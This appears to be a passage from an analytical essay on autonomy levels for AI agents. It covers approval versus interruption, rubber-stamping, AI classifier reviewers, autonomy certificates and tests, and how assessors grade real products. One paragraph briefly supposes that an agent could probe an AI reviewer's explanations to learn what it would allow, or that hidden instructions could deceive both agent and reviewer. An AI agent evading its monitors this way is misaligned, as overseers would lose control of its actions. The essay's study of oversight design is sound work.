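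Anthropic's own employees also went from intervening 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that less intervention doesn't have to mean worse work. But the agent may have needed less help, and a success rate doesn't measure the risk of rare disasters.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active monitoring than it seems. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing a request, which doesn't count as an interruption. After turning on automatic approval, that person has to interrupt to make the same correction. According to other figures from Anthropic, users refuse about 3% of requests to approve single actions. If each turn contains one request, a new user who interrupts 5% of turns might correct the agent in up to 8% of them, about the same as the experienced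 user's 9%. With five requests per turn, about 14% of turns would include a refusal and the total could reach 19%, so experienced users would be correcting the agent about half as often as new users. To tell whether oversight has eroded or changed form, we would need to count refusals and interruptions together.

The study mentions other explanations too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code at the time required new users to approve actions by default, so some of the shift may reflect people changing the settings to suit themselves. Software is also unusually easy to test. A lawyer who lets an agent draft a contract can't run the contract to see whether it works.

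Interrupting differs from approving even if the user is equally attentive. An action that needs approval waits for the user, while one that the user can only interrupt goes ahead unless they stop it in time. This difference matters little when actions are slow or easy to undo, as when an agent spends half an hour reorganizing files and can restore the old versions. But the user loses much of their oversight when an action is fast and permanent, such as sending an email, which has gone before anyone can react.

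Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its usage data suggest that many people would find such a rule tiresome. The data are less helpful for deciding whether to require approval only for a few dangerous actions, since they don't show what harm approvals prevented.

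### An approver who always clicks yes

The boundary between approver and observer is formally clear, because at level 4 some actions can't go ahead without the user's approval. It becomes less clear in practice if the user approves everything. The agent still waits for approval, but the user's decision no longer depends on what the agent proposes.

This is often called rubber-stamping, and it is hard to detect from records. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which are harmful. A careful user refuses six of the harmful ones and mistakenly refuses ten harmless ones. A careless user refuses 16 requests at random, which stops 0.16 harmful requests on average. Both records contain 984 approvals and 16 refusals. An employer could point to either as evidence that a human had reviewed every action.

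Developers of coding agents have responded partly by having the agents ask less often. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, explained that the agent normally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, so people couldn't start a large task and walk away. Auto mode leaves those decisions to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant requests, but notes that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He is more worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

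### Replacing the approver with another AI

The coding tool Cursor has a similar feature. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that many commands never reach the feature's classifier, because they are on a list of allowed commands or run in a sandbox. The classifier judges the rest by whether they fit what the user asked for and how serious a mistake would be. It can also open files, since whether a script is safe to run depends on what it contains.

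When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without involving the user. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Gomes and McPeak contrast the 7% with some business customers who previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The comparison is loose because the 40% is a share of actions at particular companies, while the 7% is a share of chats among all users. A chat with 50 actions and one interruption counts as an interrupted chat, even though only 2% of its actions were interrupted.

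These figures show that users get few interruptions, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions the classifier lets through. Gomes and McPeak tested it on 6,122 labeled examples from their own company's work, along with invented cases such as an agent reading secrets or changing live customer data, but they don't report its error rate. They also looked for cases where it gave different answers on repeated runs, such as allowing the same action six times and blocking it four times. A tired human would probably be inconsistent too, but a developer can rerun the classifier and fix the instructions that made its answers vary.

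An AI reviewer may well prevent more harm than a person who clicks "yes" out of habit. It doesn't get bored, and it can read a whole script before each run. Its mistakes may resemble the agent's, though, especially if both models come from the same developer. Hidden instructions that deceive the agent might then deceive the reviewer too. An agent trying to get around the reviewer could also use the reviewer's explanations to learn what it would allow.

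Even a perfect AI reviewer would change the user's role. If it handles every blocked action, the user sets a policy in advance but can no longer refuse individual actions, like a manager who writes the spending rules but never sees an invoice. Replacing a careless human approver with a good AI could therefore reduce expected harm while removing a form of human control.

A simple way to classify these products is by whether any consequential action still waits for a person. If some do, as with the 7% of chats that reach the user for a decision, the user is still an approver, though with much less to approve. If every block goes back to the agent and nothing waits for the user, the user is closer to an observer, whatever the product calls the setting.

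### On paper and in use

The evidence supports different verdicts for what the definitions promise and for what people do.

| Boundary | On paper | In use |
|---|---|---|
| SAE levels 2 and 3 | Passes, because the duty to watch the road moves to the car | Partly passes; some level 2 drivers stop watching, and some level 3 users may not respond |
| Operator and collaborator | Doubtful, since the user mainly hands over larger tasks | Possibly passes, if people understand less once the agent plans |
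| Collaborator and consultant | Passes if the design really prevents takeover | Unknown; collaborators may be unable to continue the agent's work |
| Consultant and approver | Doubtful, since the user mainly has less say | Unknown |
| Approver and observer | Passes if an observer can only watch or stop the agent | Passes only if some actions wait for a person who reads the requests |

The boundary between operator and collaborator may mark a real loss in people's ability to do the job without the agent, even though it looks like a matter of degree on paper. The evidence for this comes from other kinds of automation, so researchers would need to test it with agents. One group could work for an hour with an agent that only supplies information, a second with an agent that also plans the steps, and a third with an agent that plans about half of them. The researchers would then switch the agents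 off and measure how well each group finishes the job. If the third group's performance fell about halfway between the other two, the change would be gradual. If even a little planning by the agent caused most of the loss, the boundary would be principled.

The same experiment could test the boundary between collaborator and consultant by making the agent faulty instead of switching it off. Collaborators could do the agent's work by hand, while consultants could only give it instructions. If both groups produced equally good results, the power to take over would add little for that kind of work.

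To test approvers, a company could occasionally insert a fake harmful request, such as a payment to a made-up supplier, and cancel it if the user approves. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. With 20 fake requests, the careful user in the earlier example would refuse about 12 and the careless one would usually refuse none. The company should run the test over several months, since people may read the first hundred requests much more carefully than the next thousand.

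## Can a system be placed on one level? Certificates, tests and practice

A rule that treats approvers and observers differently is useful only if assessors can tell which role an agent gives its user. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, which would record an agent's level, and a test to determine that level. Other researchers have tried to grade agents from their code or from public documents, and their attempts are the best evidence so far on the application test, which is whether independent assessors would agree.

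### How an autonomy certificate would work

An autonomy certificate is a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. It covers one technical specification (the model, prompts, tools and so on) and one environment. A developer would get a certificate in four steps:

1. The developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing, along with an "autonomy case".
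2. The third party runs its own private tests to check the agent against the case.
3. If the agent passes, the third party issues a certificate for the level in the case. If it fails, the developer can revise the agent or the case and try again.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it.

An autonomy case is an argument, backed by evidence, that an agent behaves at a given level and no higher. It is modeled on the safety case, which sets out safety objectives, arguments that a system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which they hold. For a level 4 agent, one objective might be that it never makes a payment before its user approves it.

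Tests alone can't establish that an agent never acts without approval. If an agent asks for approval in all 300 test cases, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails to ask less than 1% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Over 10,000 payments, that still allows for almost 100 without approval. The developer has a much stronger case if the approval doesn't depend on the model, for example because the bank's software rejects any payment without a person's signature. The tester can then inspect that software instead of sampling the agent's behavior. Such a case is harder to make for level 3, because no software can guarantee that an agent consults its user at the right moments.

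Changing the specification or the environment can invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database, which creates new situations where the agent might need approval. The developer would then have to apply again, although the third party could review minor updates faster. This is reasonable but could be a heavy burden. If a developer changes the prompts every week and a review takes two weeks, the agent will never have a valid certificate. It is also hard to tell which updates are minor. Deleting the sentence "ask before you spend money" from a prompt is a tiny edit, but it could change the user's role from approver to observer.

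### What certificates are for

Feng and colleagues suggest several uses. Testers could focus on what matters most at an agent's level, such as long-term planning at levels 4 and 5, or the components that decide when to ask for feedback at levels 2 and 3. A developer could cite a level 3 autonomy case as part of an argument that an agent is safe, because the agent will consult its user before acting. People who combine agents from different companies could check how much each agent communicates.

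A single maximum level doesn't serve all these purposes equally well. Someone assessing risk wants to know the highest level an agent can reach. But someone assembling a team of agents wants to know how each one usually behaves, and an agent with a level 5 certificate might operate at level 2 nearly all the time.

The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. Feng and colleagues' closest analogy is Cloudflare, which provides certificates for websites that meet basic configuration requirements. A computer can check a website's configuration, but deciding whether a user has a real say in an agent's plan takes judgment.

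Nobody seems to have issued an autonomy certificate yet. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents in their index, so there was little outside testing to base certificates on.

*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes extending the kind of certificate that websites use to prove their identity. The extension would record an agent's trust level, capabilities, owner and limits on delegating work, in a standard format that other programs can read. The proposal is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard. It would help with the fourth step above, but not with deciding which level to record.

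### Testing an agent with a helper on standby

Feng and colleagues' test is called an assisted evaluation. The agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks while a user, who can be a human or another AI, stands by to help. The tester picks a success threshold *T*, such as completing 80% of the tasks, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the agent with no help. If it reaches *T*, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, run it again with a user who approves or rejects its proposals, as an approver would. If it now reaches *T*, it is at level 4.
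3. Keep adding involvement, first consultation and then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches *T*.
4. Use the record of what the user did in the successful round to assign the level.

Placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds, so a tester can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down from there.

Let *s*(*ℓ*) be the agent's success rate with the help typical of level *ℓ*. The agent's level is then the highest *ℓ* for which *s*(*ℓ*) meets the threshold *T*. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks alone, 78% with approvals and 86% with consultation.

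| Threshold *T* | Help needed to reach it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 5, observer |
| 75% | Approvals | 4, approver |
| 80% | Consultation | 3, consultant |
| 90% | More than consultation | 2 or 1, if the agent passes at all |

Raising *T* from 70% to 80% moves the agent down two levels, although the agent hasn't changed. Feng and colleagues don't recommend a value for *T*. They also define success as "exceeding" *T* but place an agent at level 5 if it achieves "at least" *T*. With *T* at 70%, the example agent, which achieves exactly 70%, is at level 5 only under the second wording.

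Fixing *T* in advance would solve only part of the problem, because success rates are uncertain. OSWorld, one of the benchmarks Feng and colleagues mention, has 369 computer tasks. A score of 78% on that many tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 82%, which includes both 75% and 80%. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points either side would take about 1,650 tasks. If an agent has to reach *T* on every main task separately, as one sentence in the proposal suggests, a single difficult task could lower its level.

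*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents with more autonomy should have to pass more test scenarios and reach a higher pass mark. If the pass marks were 80% for level 3, 90% for level 4 and 95% for level 5, the example agent would qualify only for level 3. Stricter requirements for more autonomy make more sense than a single threshold, because failures matter more when nobody is there to catch them. But the pass marks are still conventional. The paper presents them as engineering choices and doesn't derive them from anything.

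### Needing help and asking for it

A more serious problem is that the test measures how much help an agent needs, while Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how far the developer designed the agent to operate without its user. The two can differ because an agent can need a lot of help without ever asking for it.

A payments agent that has no approval step and gets a third of its invoices wrong is at level 5 by definition, because its user can only watch it or switch it off. But if *T* is 80%, it fails the first round of the test. The tester then adds approvals that the real product doesn't offer, and the agent may pass at level 4. The test therefore gives worse agents lower levels, even though their customers still have no way to stop a wrong payment.

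A very capable coding agent could have the opposite problem. Suppose it can complete 95% of its tasks alone, but its software makes it wait for approval before every command. If the tester turns off the approval requirement for the first round, the agent comes out at level 5, although its users would never run it that way. If the tester leaves the requirement on and nobody responds, the agent completes nothing alone and probably comes out at level 4, which is the correct level. Feng and colleagues describe the first round as a test of "fully autonomous capabilities", which suggests that the tester should turn the requirement off.

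The proposal comes closer to its own definition where it calls for evaluations to measure the involvement "requested by an agent". A developer can at least partly decide how often an agent makes requests. But another sentence in the proposal describes finding the minimum involvement an agent needs to pass, which is a different quantity.

The result also depends on who helps. An agent might reach 86% with an experienced accountant as its consultant and 75% with a student. At the lowest levels, the user can do most of the work, so the test measures the user more than the agent. More help doesn't always improve the result. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that people may introduce errors when the information is too complex for them to follow. An agent that scores 82% alone and 79% with approvals would fail both rounds if *T* were 85%.

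Knowing how much help an agent needs is still useful. If an agent completes only 70% of its tasks without approvals, that is a good reason to require them. The test is therefore a decent way to decide the highest level at which an agent should be allowed to operate, but a certificate also needs the level at which the agent does operate, and the test is a poor way to find that out.

### A repaired test

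A better procedure would measure the two separately. The tester could first classify the agent as customers receive it, by trying the user's controls. For example, the tester could give the agent a task that involves payments and then ignore all its requests. If the agent makes the payments without a reply, the user isn't an approver of payments. If it holds them, the tester could refuse one and see whether the rest of the job continues. The tester could also try to change the plan halfway through and take over part of the work. These checks correspond to the controls that Feng and colleagues list as essential at each level.

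The tester would then measure the agent's success rate with those controls in place. The agent in the earlier example would be rated "level 4, 78%" if it shipped with approvals and "level 5, 70%" if it shipped without them. *T* would no longer affect the level, only whether the third party issues a certificate. With *T* at 75%, it would certify the version with approvals and reject the one without.

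*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a scale that would suit this procedure. At level A0 an agent can only observe, and at A1 it can analyze and make proposals. At A2 it can take a consequential action only after human approval "or equivalent external confirmation". At A3 it can act by itself within set limits, and at A4 it can also delegate authority to other agents. An assessor could distinguish A1, A2 and A3 by checking whether the agent can act and, if so, whether it has to wait for approval. The allowance for external confirmation weakens A2 somewhat, because it might let another AI give the approval. The paper presents the scale as part of its own scheme and doesn't claim that it applies universally.

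The repaired test has limits too. The tester still has to decide which actions are consequential, and may not think of the situation in which an agent acts without asking. The test also doesn't clearly separate consultants from approvers, since users in both roles can influence the work and the tester has to judge how much influence is enough.

### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) graded agents by inspecting their orchestration code, the software that connects a model to its tools and its user, without running the agents. This is cheaper than running an agent on hundreds of tasks, and the agent can't do any damage during the assessment. They define autonomy more broadly than Feng and colleagues, grading an agent's possible impact as well as people's oversight of it.

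The agents were ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework. Three researchers scored each application on five attributes.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the computer it runs on | The internet and the computer itself | 0.60 |
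| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit | No limit | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0.47 |

Some of these scores are easy to find in the code. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never", and another setting controls whether code runs in a container.

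The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters that corrects for chance. If *P* is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and *Pₑ* is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*)/(1 − *Pₑ*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial.

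The low figure for actions is less worrying than it seems, because the final scores put eight of the ten applications in the highest category and raters would often have agreed by chance. If the individual ratings had the same 80/20 split, chance agreement would be 68%, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that raters agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation gives about 84% for human involvement. The difference is real but small, and all these figures are rough because there were only ten applications.

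This is encouraging evidence for the application test, but settings can hide important differences. Cihon and colleagues note that one part of a system may talk to a person while many other parts run without any human input. They say two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one such part, and the rest run unsupervised. The scoring guide puts mixed arrangements in the middle, but the final scores for human involvement put GraphRAG in the lowest category of autonomy and Dream Team in the highest. Other details of the code may explain this.

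Code inspection also misses what happens only when an agent runs. An inspector can see that an agent may ask for approval, but not whether it asks at sensible moments or how it reacts to the answer. Outside services can change what the agent can do, and its actions can alter its environment in ways that affect its later behavior. Cihon and colleagues wonder whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information. They think the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

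An assessor could combine the two methods by reading the code to find which controls exist, then running the agent to see whether they work. But outsiders often can't read the code. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 agents in their index were entirely closed-source.

### Thirty products and their ranges

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, is the largest attempt so far to apply the user-role levels to real products. They chose 30 of 95 candidates: 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 tools for automating business tasks. For each one they filled in 45 fields, including its autonomy level.

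Seven of the researchers did this using public documents and demonstrations. They sometimes opened accounts to look at a product's interface, but didn't run experiments on the agents' behavior. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The developers then had four weeks to send corrections, but only four gave substantive responses.

Most of the agents got a range of levels rather than a single one.

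| Product | Level | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 2–4 | The kind of request; sensitive steps such as checkout need approval |
| Claude Code | 1–4 | The mode, from planning only to automatic approval |
| Perplexity Comet | 4–5 | Unclear, since it proceeds by itself once started |
| HubSpot Breeze | 1–3 in design, 5 when deployed | Whether a person is building the agent or an event has triggered it |

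A range doesn't necessarily mean the scale has failed. Claude Code has several modes, and each may fit one level reasonably well. Building an agent in HubSpot Breeze is also different from leaving the finished agent running. Grading each mode of an agent separately, as SAE does with a car's features, would remove much of the range.

Some ranges are harder to explain in this way. Comet's users cannot get involved once a task has started, which fits level 5 but not level 4. Staufer and colleagues also give a range of 3 to 5 to "deep research", a feature of chat assistants that investigates a question at length. Feng and colleagues had put Google's version at level 3. The products may differ, but the range covers both agents that consult their users and agents that give them no say.

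The level also depends on which settings the assessor considers. HubSpot Breeze requires approval by default, so an assessor grading those settings might choose level 4. Staufer and colleagues graded the most capable version a customer could readily set up, which can run without approval. Their choice is sensible for assessing the worst case, but it is misleading about the system as used by customers who keep the defaults.

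They report discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, or 2.7%, all of which they resolved through discussion. This overall rate is low, but they don't report a separate one for autonomy levels. Only 30 of the fields contain a level, so the annotators could have disagreed about every one without exceeding the total of 37, though that is very unlikely. Many other fields, such as a product's price or where its developer is incorporated, are also much easier to fill in than an autonomy level.

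Even a low rate of disagreement among these annotators might not carry over to other assessors. One annotator, Feng, helped design the scale, and the annotators discussed difficult cases and revised their instructions together. A stronger test would have several outside assessors independently choose a level for each product, using the same evidence about the same mode. The researchers could then report agreement at each boundary, since assessors might agree almost perfectly about who is an observer but hardly at all about who is a consultant.

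Users would benefit from clearer levels too. Staufer and colleagues warn that people may not realize when a request to a chat assistant will trigger real actions, because the same interface answers simple questions and carries out tasks on the web. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they didn't know how far it would go. Shome and colleagues call this "prompt gambling".

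### One coding agent on three scales

An agent can be at a low level on one scale and the top level on another, even when assessors agree on everything about how it works. For example, a coding agent might run in a sandbox with no network connection. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it makes its own plan, writes new code and runs it, but asks the programmer to approve each command first.

| Scale | What it grades | Most natural level | Another defensible level |
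|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The AI's role | 2 of 0–5, consultant | 4, expert |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 4 of 1–5, approver | 1, operator |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Who controls the program | Top of five, fully autonomous | Fourth, multi-step agent |

On DeepMind's scale, the agent fits both level 2, because it acts only when invoked, and level 4, because it then drives the work. Level 2 seems more natural, since writing code is one of DeepMind's examples of that level.

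On Feng and colleagues' scale, the programmer is an approver (level 4), since the agent does the planning and the programmer only says yes or no. But "approval before actions" is a required control for level 1, while level 4 requires approval only for consequential actions, so an assessor who looked at this control alone might choose level 1. Level 4 still fits better, because level 1 also requires the user to manage the planning. If the programmer can edit the agent's files at any time, one could also argue for level 2.

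Mitchell and colleagues' table puts the agent at the top level, whether or not anyone approves its commands. But if the sandbox counts as a predefined constraint, the agent isn't fully autonomous by their definition, and the closest remaining level is "multi-step agent".

On Simmler and Frischknecht's scale, which Cihon and colleagues include in their comparison of autonomy levels, a human approves the AI's actions at level 2. On Mirsky's scale, the coding agent's level would depend on whether it can recognize the limits of its competence.

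These answers don't contradict each other, because the scales grade different things. But a level number is useless unless the scale is named. A law that applied to agents at "level 4 and above" would cover this coding agent on Feng and colleagues' scale and exempt it on DeepMind's, at least on the most natural readings.

Using names instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. On DeepMind's scale, the level names describe the AI's role and "consultant" is just below "collaborator", while on Feng and colleagues' scale they describe the user's role and "consultant" is just above "collaborator". A company that advertises a "consultant-level" agent could therefore be selling one that waits for its user's questions or one that works by itself and occasionally asks for the user's opinion.
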